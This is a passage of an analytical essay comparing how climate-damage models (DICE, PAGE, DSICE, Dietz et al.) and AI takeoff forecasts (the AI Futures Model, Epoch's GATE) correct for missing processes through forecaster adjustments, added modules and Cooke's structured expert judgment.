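$$D = 0.622\,T^{1.5} + 1.775\,C\,T^{1.5} + 1.997\,G\,T$$

where $D$ is the loss as a percentage of world output and $T$ is the warming. $C$ is 1 for estimates that include catastrophic damage and 0 for the rest, and $G$ does the same for damage to economic growth. At 3°C the ordinary damage comes to 3.2% of output. Catastrophes add 9.2 percentage points, for a total of 12.5%, and damage to growth would bring it to about 18.5%.

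An allowance of 9.2 points is far larger than anything in the standard version of DICE, but its standard error is 9.7 points, so the data are consistent with zero, or with the single point that Barrage and Nordhaus add for tipping points. The growth term relies on the study by Kotz and colleagues that *Nature* retracted. When Howard and Sterner replaced it with a 2025 study by Bearpark and colleagues, the growth term at 3°C fell from 6.0 points to 3.1. They also weighted the catastrophe and growth terms by another study's probabilities, about 60% each, that such damage belongs in the total. This gave a total of 12.6%, or 7.1% with Dietz's tipping-point estimate in place of the catastrophe term.

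The method at least bases its allowance on existing studies, but it only works for effects that some of those studies include. If hardly any study prices biodiversity loss, the regression cannot estimate its cost. Studies that include a catastrophe usually rely on a guess about its size, so the regression averages other people's judgments.

Users of Howard and Sterner's 2017 results have treated the catastrophe term differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency used the curve without catastrophes in its 2023 estimates of the harm from greenhouse gases. DICE-2023 has an alternative damage setting that raises the 2017 curve by 25%, the percentage Nordhaus used earlier, and adds catastrophes, which brings the loss at 3°C to 9.0%.

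Takeoff modellers can't yet copy the regression. They have only a handful of models, many descended from Davidson's, and too few include any given friction for a comparison to show its effect.

### Adjusting the forecast instead of the model

The AI Futures Project corrects the result instead of a coefficient. Its forecasters run the AI Futures Model with their own parameters, publish the output, and then publish what they believe after allowing for factors outside the model. In the AI Futures Project's post of December 2025, Eli Lifland made these changes:

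| Lifland's forecast | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Median date of the Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| 90th percentile of that date | 2062 | 2085 |
| Chance of reaching superintelligence within 1 year of the Automated Coder | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of reaching it within 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the arrival date later mainly because the model might have unnoticed mistakes and limitations, and because it implicitly assumes that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. He guessed that modelling data properly would delay the Automated Coder a bit, at least if AI-generated training data turned out to be a poor substitute.

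Lifland adjusted the model's takeoff to be faster because the model omits the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. These take longer to get going than the automation of software research, but he thought a year might be enough for them to matter. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company with a vast supply of AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power. He thought unknown errors, taken alone, were more likely to make the real takeoff slower than the model's, but he gave these omissions more weight.

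Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, adjusted less. His intuition was that coding would be fully automated within five years, and that events would follow the *AI 2027* scenario with a delay of a year or two. The model gave later dates, and he decided that his intuition was probably at fault. Progress in task length had sped up since 2024, but he suspected that this came from companies rapidly expanding one kind of training, which they could not keep doing at the same pace. He also had private information that pointed to earlier dates. He kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions, with a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no human-level AI by 2050.

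For takeoff, Kokotajlo shifted some probability from the slow end to the fast end, in a distribution he said he had "just eyeballed". In the model's simulations, an early Automated Coder tends to go with a fast takeoff. He doubted this pattern because he thought a late one might lead to an extremely fast takeoff, since so much computing power would have built up by then, but he left the question for later.

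### Shape and spread

If the true damage curve bends sharply at some temperature, as Weitzman's does, a fixed multiplier can't reproduce the bend because it scales losses by the same proportion at every temperature. Raising the conventional quadratic by 25% increases its loss at 6°C from 7.9% to 9.9% of output, whereas Weitzman's curve gives 50%. Matching Weitzman at 6°C would take a multiplier of 6.3, which would also raise the estimated loss from warming so far from about 0.5% of world output to more than 3%.

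An allowance stated as an amount can still rise smoothly with temperature. Barrage and Nordhaus build their amounts into the single coefficient of the damage function, which has the same effect as multiplying the surveyed damage by 1.93 at every temperature. They warn that they calibrated the function for 1 to 4°C, and that it does not reflect thresholds that might appear at 1.5 or 2°C beyond those in Dietz's study. Howard and Sterner estimate the exponent from their data, but their catastrophe term uses the same exponent as ordinary damage, so it also rises smoothly from the first tenth of a degree.

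Lifland's adjustment changed the shape of the distribution. In December 2025 he moved the model's median from about five years away to about six and a half, a third longer. Stretching the whole distribution by a third would have put the 90th percentile in the mid-2070s, but he put it at 2085, which suggests that he distrusted the model most about the far future. On takeoff, he added four percentage points to the chance that superintelligence follows within a year and thirteen to the chance that it follows in the second or third year. This fits his reason for the adjustment, because new chip factories take time to have any effect.

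But adjusting milestones one by one can put their medians in the wrong order. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update wrote that Kokotajlo's adjusted median for an AI that can do all AI research was December 2028, while his median for an AI that matches top experts in virtually every field was November 2028. The research milestone should come first, and in any model where it always does, its median can't be the later one. If the reader copied the dates correctly, adjusting by hand broke an order that the model guarantees.

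Brendan Halstead, a colleague of theirs, got around the problem by adjusting the individual simulations, as he described in the same AI Futures Project update. Automating chip production should make very long takeoffs rare, but the model omits it, so he gave each run a maximum length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. This halves the model's probability of a takeoff longer than five years. To allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another, he also gave each run a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. The numbers are still guesses, but each simulation remains a single sequence of events, and the corrections change only the runs that the omitted processes would have affected.

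### What happened to the adjustments in 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New measurements from METR were one cause. Both men also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time for task length, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo was so impressed by a new AI, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. This cut is also a judgmental adjustment, but because it changes an input, comparing the model's output with the final forecast won't reveal it.

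In August the group added two other ways of estimating when the Automated Coder arrives, one from how much AI speeds up programmers and one from AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to the one from task lengths. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. Lifland repeated his two reasons for a later date almost word for word. Halstead thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and cut these to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo followed the model but moved the date a month earlier and became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the methods share most of one model and the same person's guesses went into all three.

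Between December and August, new data and revised inputs moved Lifland's median about two and a half years earlier. That shift was larger than the year-and-a-half allowance he had added in December for errors and data shortages.

In November, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments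 deliberately slow down.

This evidence also has weaknesses. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which it considered proprietary, so outsiders can't check METR's estimate. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's own records to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than these kinds of forecasts assume. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks forecasts of faster progress are warranted but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

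If METR is roughly right, the allowance for unknown errors moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Lifland's main argument for the allowance was his experience with the group's 2025 model. One version of that model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028. He moved the date to 2030, and by the end of 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But he was comparing his adjustment with a newer model by the same group, not with actual events. Judged by the November forecast, the old model's December 2028 was closer than his 2030, though still too late.

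Climate modellers have an easier task here because they know that their correction should go upwards. Nobody knows which way the undiscovered errors in a takeoff model push its forecast. Kokotajlo's response to such errors was sounder in December, when he left the median alone and widened the range on both sides, than in August, when he narrowed it. Three months after narrowing it, he saw a result that was very unlikely under his model.

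### Counting the same thing twice

An allowance without a derivation is hard to revise. Lifland gives one total for unknown errors and data shortages, so if companies turned out to have plenty of data, nobody could say how many months to remove from the total. Even the people who make such an allowance can be unclear about what it covers. In August the group acknowledged that its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. From then on, they all forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as technically feasible.

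Halstead himself raised the risk of double counting. He wondered whether AI's unreliable judgment and its failure to do what people intend would hold back the automation of coding. These problems have already been limiting how much AI speeds up programmers, so the measured trend should already include them, and subtracting more for them would count them twice. He saw an exception if those weaknesses improve more slowly than technical skill, because they would then limit AI more than they have so far, and the trend would slow.

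His test applies to Lifland's allowance for data too. AI companies have had to find training data throughout the period the trend covers, so a later date is justified only if data will become scarcer relative to chips and algorithms than it has been. Lifland's remark about AI-generated data suggests he had something like this in mind, but he didn't say how much scarcer he expected data to become.

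Forecasters who start from a model's number may also be subject to what psychologists call anchoring, in which people tend to adjust a given figure too little even when they have good reason to distrust it. We can't prove that this happened to Kokotajlo, who had reasons for deferring to the model. Still, in December he gave up an intuition that a sequence like the one in *AI 2027* would take a year or two longer than in the scenario, and by November his forecast had moved further in that direction than the intuition would have taken it. Forecasters could guard against anchoring by writing down a date before they run the model. The group already takes a similar precaution with its inputs. Its members tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland looked at those of a simplified version.

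### Two numbers instead of one

The AI Futures Project publishes the model's output and the forecaster's view separately, so a reader who finds Lifland's reasons unconvincing can use the model's date of late 2030 instead. Readers can also compare the accuracy of the two as events unfold. Lifland could not have compared his own forecast of 2030 with the old model's December 2028 if he had quietly changed a parameter until the model gave a date he was comfortable with.

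Barrage and Nordhaus list the parts of their damage estimate separately, so anyone who rejects the 0.5% added by judgment can remove it and rerun DICE with a coefficient of 0.00291 instead of 0.003467. But an official who receives only the social cost of carbon sees a single price that already includes the allowance.

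## Adding the missing process to the model

An allowance is easier to defend if the modeller works it out from the process itself, and the most thorough way to do that is to give the process its own set of equations, called a module. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, found 52 papers that had done this for at least one climate tipping point. Many of the modules were crude. Some economists abruptly raised the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, or cut world output by an arbitrary amount. Only 21 of the papers based their modules on the physics of the process.

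To add a tipping point to a model, an economist has to specify how the chance that it starts rises with temperature, how long the change takes, and what the change does. It may reduce output directly or feed back on the climate, for example by releasing methane that causes more warming.

How long a change takes after it becomes unavoidable matters a great deal. Kopp, Shwom and colleagues (2016), in *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks*, distinguish the moment when a change becomes unavoidable from the change itself. They report that warming of about 2.8°C would probably raise the sea by about 0.6 metres by 2100 but commit the world to about 6.4 metres in the long run. If the rest of the rise took millennia, people might adapt at little cost, so a module that counts the whole loss at the moment of tipping would exaggerate the harm.

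### PAGE and DSICE

PAGE, one of the three best-known cost-benefit models, combines all large catastrophes into a single event, the "discontinuity". *The PAGE09 Integrated Assessment Model* (Hope 2011) describes the 2009 version. The chance of a discontinuity is zero until warming passes a tolerable level, most likely 3°C but possibly anywhere from 2 to 4°C. Each further degree adds about 20 percentage points to the chance. A discontinuity costs a region about 15% of its output, with a range of 5 to 25%, and the loss builds up gradually. With the central values, warming of 5°C brings a 40% chance of losing 15%, or an expected loss of 6%.

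PAGE09's average social cost of carbon is $106 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It is under $12 in 5% of runs, over $290 in another 5%, and about $1,000 in a few. The highest values arise when a little extra carbon makes a discontinuity possible sooner.

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks*, rebuilt an older version of DICE with chance events and called the result DSICE. The chance that tipping starts in a given year is

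$$p_t = 1-e^{-\lambda\,(T_t-T_0)}$$

where $T_t$ is the warming in that year and $T_0$ is the level below which tipping cannot start. With their central value of 0.0035 for $\lambda$, each degree above $T_0$ adds about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly chance. If the world stayed 2°C above $T_0$ for a century, the chance that tipping starts at some point would be about 50%. In PAGE the risk depends on how warm the world gets, and in DSICE it also depends on how long the world stays warm.

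Once tipping starts in DSICE, nothing can stop it, even if the planet cools. The loss grows in stages over 50 years on average and then stays at its final level, which averages 5% of output. The planner learns the size of the final loss only when tipping begins.

The risk of tipping raises today's social cost of carbon even if tipping never happens. An extra tonne makes later years slightly warmer and therefore slightly riskier, and the planner will pay to avoid that. Cai and colleagues calculate a social cost for 2005 of $189 per tonne of carbon (about $52 per tonne of carbon dioxide), five times the $38 per tonne of carbon they get when they ignore tipping. Yet in their simulations, where the planner cuts emissions fast enough to keep warming to around 2°C, there is a 75% chance that no tipping starts before 2150.

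The fivefold increase overstates the module's effect. The $38 appears to come from a version with Nordhaus's assumptions about how society weighs consumption now against consumption later. Cai and colleagues prefer assumptions that give more weight to losses suffered by our richer descendants, which raise the figure to $94 before tipping risk is added. The threat of tipping then doubles it. Under assumptions closer to Nordhaus's, the threat adds only about 30 to 40%. Risk aversion explains little of the increase, since the figure is still $171 for a planner who hardly minds risk.

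DSICE also shows that the effects of separate modules may not be additive. The figure is $61 when Cai and colleagues add uncertainty about economic growth alone, $189 with tipping alone, and $125 with both. They warn against studying such risks in isolation and then combining the results by an ad hoc rule.

This took a few million processor hours on a supercomputer to model a single tipping point under a wide range of settings. Barrage and Nordhaus keep DICE small because a large model is hard to run under many assumptions, and that reason applies strongly here.

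### Eight tipping points in one model

Dietz and colleagues were able to cover more tipping points because they did not try to find the best policy. They took future emissions as given and calculated the harm from one more tonne of emissions. They rebuilt tipping-point modules from separate studies inside one model, so that all the modules used the same emissions, economic growth and discounting. They kept the original equations and parameters wherever possible, which left them little room to adjust a module to get a total they preferred. Then they ran the model 10,000 times. The table shows how each module affects the rest of the model and how much it changes the social cost of carbon.

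| Tipping point | What the module changes | Change in the social cost of carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Release of methane frozen in the seabed | Methane emissions | +13.1% |
| Thawing of permafrost | Carbon dioxide and methane emissions | +8.4% |
| Collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet | Sea level | +2.9% |
| Collapse of the Greenland ice sheet | Sea level | +1.8% |
| Changes in the Indian summer monsoon | India's output | +1.3% |
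| Dieback of the Amazon rainforest | Carbon dioxide emissions | +0.1% |
| Slowdown of the Atlantic overturning current | Temperature in each country | −1.4% |
| Loss of Arctic sea ice and snow | Heat that the planet absorbs | −1.7% |
| All eight together | | +24.5% |

The social cost of carbon rises on average from about $52 to $65 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or about 25%, but most runs show a smaller increase. The median increase is 18.8%, and in three-quarters of the runs it is under 22.5%. At the 99.5th percentile, the increase is 132%. When Dietz and colleagues also varied the emissions, the discounting and the form of the damage, the average increase grew to 42.8%, and the social cost of carbon at least doubled in about a tenth of the runs.

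Some modules deserve more trust than others. Three published studies of permafrost lead to similar increases. For seabed methane, which contributes the most, the increase ranges from 4 to 49% depending on how much methane escapes, and scientists disagree widely about that amount.

Running the same model with and without the modules shows their effect, whereas updating the whole model at once mixes it with the effects of other changes. Kikstra (2021) compared PAGE09 with PAGE-ICE, the later version that supplied the sea-ice module, and found that PAGE-ICE gave a social cost of carbon about twice as high. But PAGE-ICE also revised the economic part of the model, so the doubling doesn't measure the cost of the added climate processes alone.

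Dietz and colleagues estimate that the eight tipping points lower consumption by about 1% at 3°C of warming, and Barrage and Nordhaus put that figure into DICE-2023. Dietz and colleagues estimate a loss of about 1.4% at 6°C, but DICE gives 4% because its formula makes the loss grow with the square of warming.

### Is 1.4% believable?

Keen, Lenton and colleagues dispute the 1.4% figure in *Estimates of economic and environmental damages from tipping points cannot be reconciled*. They point out that the Earth was last 6°C warmer some 40 million years ago, and they find it inconceivable that people could lose critical parts of today's climate and be only 1.4% poorer. They also distrust some of the studies behind the modules. In one, the loss of the Atlantic current raises world output, while other research predicts a catastrophic decline in food production. They criticise a formula for harms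 without a market price, such as damage to ecosystems, for resting on a single, arbitrary point.

Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Keen et al*, agree that their own estimates are probably too low, as they wrote in the original paper. Their model leaves out some tipping points, some links between them and some kinds of harm. But the 1.4% is only the extra loss from tipping points, on top of the much larger loss from the warming itself. The formula that Keen and colleagues criticize plays no part in the main results, and the alternative they offer wrongly assumes that all American environmental spending in the 1990s went on climate change.

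The reply corrects a misreading, but 1.4% is hard to believe even as an extra loss. The likely reason for the figure is how the modules connect to the rest of the model. Only the monsoon module lowers output directly. The others change emissions, heat, temperature or sea level, and the ordinary damage functions convert those changes into money. The Atlantic current's slowdown counts as a gain because it spares some countries part of their warming, and the module has no term for its effects on rainfall, wind or marine life. The Amazon adds almost nothing to the loss because its module counts only the carbon released, about five years' worth of fossil and industrial emissions at current rates. Even after a module adds a missing physical process, the damage function still limits how accurate the estimate of the harm can be.

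If that function changes so that warming permanently slows growth instead of reducing each year's output, the eight tipping points raise the model's social cost of carbon by 87%. Dietz and colleagues say the latest evidence doesn't support such an extreme assumption.

### GATE's results for 2025 and 2027

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027 under its default settings, which they consider extremely unlikely. Growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of all tasks. Explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, requires AI that can do roughly 50 to 70% of them.

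In GATE, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with Stargate, OpenAI's plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. If all of that money had been spent in 2025, it would have been 2% of the optimal amount. The optimum is this high because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that each year.

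Potlogea and Ho don't know why the gap is so large. AI companies may expect to keep only a small part of the benefits, or investors may fear regulation and special taxes. The cost of automating physical work is uncertain, and people tend to expect the future to resemble the present. GATE may also be wrong in some important way that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they would weigh this against the harm AI might do.

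The planner's optimum describes what would be best under GATE's assumptions, so low investment in the real world does not refute it. But the figure of 23% growth in 2027 fails as a forecast even if the optimum is correct, because it depends on the investments of the preceding years having been made, and nobody invested anything like $25 trillion in 2025.

### Three brakes on growth

While developing GATE, its builders looked for missing processes that might tame these results, and they added three that users can switch on:

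- The research wedge makes the planner undervalue AI research. It stands for companies that invest less than would be best for society because they can't capture the full value of what they discover.
- Investor uncertainty replaces the planner's perfect foresight with doubt. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could do them all. These beliefs change as the results come in.
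- A restriction on labour keeps people whose work AI takes over from moving to other tasks. Potlogea and Ho call this assumption pessimistic.

The wedge hardly changes investment for 2025. Together with investor uncertainty, it lowers that investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion. With all three brakes on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about the peak rate of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth is still explosive around the point of full automation.

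That last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the brake on labour weakens as automation advances. GATE has a parameter, $\rho$, for how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others, and its default value is −0.65. Suppose that all tasks count equally and that AI supplies unlimited labour for a share $f$ of them. If the people who used to do those tasks stop working, the economy's effective labour grows at most by a factor of

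$$(1-f)^{1/\rho}$$

and if they all move to the remaining tasks, the limit is higher by a further factor of $1/(1-f)$. The table gives the limits for several values of $f$.

| Tasks that AI does | Limit if workers move to other tasks | Limit if they stop working |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 70% | 21 times | 6.4 times |
| 90% | 350 times | 35 times |
| 99% | 120,000 times | 1,200 times |
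| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Keeping workers from moving has a real effect at every stage, but near full automation the limit it sets is so high that it hardly matters. Investor uncertainty should fade even earlier. Once AI can do more than 30% of tasks, investors know 30% is not its ceiling, so by the time AI reaches 40% their doubts have gone and only the delay they caused remains. Potlogea and Ho treat explosive growth as a robust result because it still occurs under all three brakes, but two of the three could do little to prevent it once AI can do nearly everything, so this is weak evidence of robustness.

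The brakes are therefore more informative about the early years. Cutting investment from 24% to 15% of output closes little of the gap between the model and reality, so most of what holds real investors back lies outside both the wedge and this form of uncertainty.

### Guesses inside the module

A new module has its own parameters, and these may be no better known than the allowance it replaces. PAGE's central value for the loss from a tipping point is 15% of output, while DSICE's is 5%. Cai and colleagues varied the chance of tipping, its speed and the damage it does over ranges that they thought reflected scientific opinion. With their usual assumptions about risk and time, the social cost of carbon ranged from $111 per tonne of carbon to well over $500.

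Kopp and colleagues describe where some of these numbers came from. For a 1999 version of DICE, Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer doubled the average probability of a catastrophe from a survey of experts, without explaining why. The resulting allowance made up about two-thirds of the model's total damage. When Cai, Lenton and Lontzek put five interacting tipping points into a model in 2016, they also took the probabilities from experts, but set the economic losses by intuition. Keen and colleagues cite a calculation by Lenton and his associates in which tipping points raise the social cost of carbon in DICE more than eightfold. Estimates of the increase thus range from 24.5% to more than 700%, mostly because economists make different assumptions about the losses.

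Breaking one guess into several can still improve a model if some of the parts can be measured. Scientists have estimated that the Arctic permafrost holds at least 1,300 to 1,600 billion tonnes of carbon, and laboratory tests show how fast some of it decays when it thaws. These measurements help constrain a permafrost module, which may be why the published versions agree. GATE's restriction on labour could gain similar support, since economists can study how quickly people find other work after a machine takes over their job. The 50% chance that AI stalls at 30% of tasks has no such basis, so it is a judgmental adjustment written as an equation.

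### Stopping at a believable answer

Potlogea and Ho also worry that the more bottlenecks they add to moderate GATE's predictions, the more they may be forcing the model to produce the answer they want. They therefore leave the three brakes off by default.

They looked for missing processes that slow growth because the growth figures seemed too high. A modeller who searches in only one direction and stops when the result looks sensible will end up near whatever looked sensible at the start. GATE also lacks processes that would speed growth up, such as productivity growth outside AI, and critics have called it both too cautious and too aggressive.

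A modeller can bring the result for 2027 down to a believable level without adding the right process to the model. Suppose one version of GATE reaches 3% growth in 2027 by making investors more doubtful, and another reaches it by making chip factories much more expensive to expand. In the first version, investment jumps as soon as AI passes the level at which investors feared it would stall. In the second, growth stays low for as long as the factories are hard to build. The two versions give the same growth for 2027 but may give very different growth for 2035, much as Weitzman's damage curve and the quadratic match at 1.5°C and diverge at 6°C.

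Dietz and colleagues guarded against this partly by using modules that others had written for other purposes, and by keeping the two that lowered the social cost of carbon. Takeoff modellers have few published modules to borrow, but they can still choose each process based on the evidence for it, set its parameters before running the model, and include processes that speed up takeoff as well as ones that slow it down. They should also publish the results with each module on and off, a comparison that GATE users can already run themselves.

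The model's builders then don't believe the forecast from its default run. That run is still more useful than one they had adjusted until it gave 3% growth, because readers can tell that something is missing from a model that predicts the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027.

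## Structured expert judgment

Potlogea and Ho themselves chose the 50% chance that AI stalls. They could have asked a panel of experts, as climate researchers often do when neither data nor models can supply a number. Structured expert judgment is a formal procedure for collecting experts' probabilities and combining them, often weighting each expert by their answers to test questions.

In a survey, someone sends a questionnaire to many people and reports the average or median response. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes elicitation as a longer process. Analysts define each quantity precisely, test the questions, and train the experts to express beliefs as probabilities. They then interview the experts, give them feedback and document the results. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) advises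 against mailing questionnaires to large groups to measure uncertainty.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method around 1990. Unlike most alternatives, it tests the experts. Nuclear safety researchers were early users, and in 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for estimating the social cost of carbon.

### How Cooke's method scores an expert

Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the analysts want answered. The test questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't. For each quantity, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. General-knowledge questions make poor tests, because experts do no better on them than other people and their results don't predict how well they judge questions in their own field. Unpublished data and forthcoming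 reports are better sources of test questions.

The method scores accuracy by checking where the true values fall relative to an expert's percentiles. If the percentiles are right, about one true value in ten should fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th. Colson and Cooke give the chance that such an expert will still have several true values outside the range on ten questions: 7% for three or more, 1% for four or more and 0.2% for five or more.

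The full calculation uses all four intervals that the three percentiles create. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The first one measures the mismatch:

$$T = 2\sum_{k=1}^{4} n_k \ln\frac{n_k}{e_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of true values in interval $k$, and $e_k$ is the expected number, which is 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the questions for the four intervals in order. An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. The accuracy score, also called calibration, is the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles are right. It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom and ranges from 0 to 1.

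An expert could score well by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards information:

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

$p_k$ is the probability of each interval (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), and $r_k$ is the share of the scale it covers. The scale for a question spans all the experts' answers and the true value, plus a margin of 10% at each end. Narrow ranges give a high $I$. The analysts average $I$ over the questions and multiply it by the accuracy score to set the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

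### Three experts and twenty questions

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla each answer twenty test questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would expect 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values to fall in the four intervals. To keep the arithmetic simple, each expert's ranges cover the same share of the scale on every question, with the median in the middle.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 7, 6, 3 |
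| Share of the scale that the 90% range covers | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy score | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.026 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 0.79 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.045 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 31% | 69% | 0% |

Carla's narrow ranges miss the true value seven times out of twenty, and her high information score doesn't make up for those misses. Ben is less accurate than Ana, but his ranges are half as wide, so he gets more than twice her weight. In real studies, accuracy usually affects the weights more than it does here. Colson and Cooke report that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude.

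Suppose that on a target question Ana gives a 20% chance that the sea rises by more than a metre, Ben 10% and Carla 1%. The weighted forecast is 13%, while the simple average is 10%.

The method averages the experts' probabilities, not their percentiles. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives 5 to 6, a range both experts consider very unlikely, whereas averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) checked a proposed "consensus" method that amounts to averaging percentiles in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*. Its forecast failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 panels.

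### Evidence for the weights, and its limits

Across 49 studies conducted since 2006, with 530 experts, Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. Seniority doesn't predict who will pass. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine well-qualified experts had accuracy scores from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and only two received any weight. Colson and Cooke also report that experts' ratings of each other correlate with experience and publications but not with performance.

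*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises the objection that early comparisons favoured Cooke's method because they scored the weighted forecast on the same questions used to set the weights. To avoid this, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecast beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. The improvement came from narrower ranges, while average accuracy was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights.

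They also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members. If they were, the real panel's average accuracy should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in only two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts really are more accurate than others.

The weights of individual experts are much less certain. Cooke and colleagues took a study of ice sheets that had 16 test questions and recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13. Eight of the 20 experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from zero to one. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that Robert Clemen, a critic of the method, has suggested it probably needs more than ten test questions.

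More test questions help only if they are independent. Calleo notes that they often share a cause, such as an economic shock that hits several regions. If the shock surprises everybody, a good expert misses many questions at once and looks incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Ana, Ben and Carla's twenty questions were worth only twelve, a simple correction would lift Carla's accuracy score from 0.026 to 0.13. She would then pass the cutoff and receive more than a fifth of the weight.

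### Nordhaus's nineteen respondents

William Nordhaus had already interviewed experts about climate damage before Cooke's method reached the field. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, questioned nineteen people, including himself. Ten were economists, four were other social scientists, and five were natural scientists or engineers. He asked how much world output would fall in three scenarios, and eighteen people answered. Keen and colleagues reproduce the results for the respondents' central estimates:

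| Scenario | Median loss | Mean loss | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C of warming by 2090 | 1.9% | 3.6% | 0% | 21% |
| 6°C by 2175 | 4.7% | 6.1% | 0% | 35% |
| 6°C by 2090 | 5.5% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 62% |

The eight economists who worked mainly outside environmental economics expected about a thirtieth as much damage as the natural scientists expected. One climate scientist refused to give a figure. He considered a single global temperature a very poor summary of the climate, and marvelled that economists could estimate economic loss from it.

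The IPCC's 2014 report included the mean of 3.6% as one of its damage estimates. One of the eighteen answers, 21%, accounts for almost a third of that mean. The two groups disagree by a factor of thirty, so their average depends mostly on how many people from each group the interviewer invited. A panel of ten natural scientists and five economists would have produced a much higher mean, even if each group's views stayed the same.

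Nordhaus used no test questions. They could have shown which respondents understood their own uncertainty, though hardly which profession was right about 2090. Later economists mostly dealt with the problem by surveying a narrower group. A more recent survey went to every economist who had published climate research in the field's leading journals, and PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* reports 738 replies. This approach excludes economists with no background in the subject, but also natural scientists.

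### Tipping points and ice sheets

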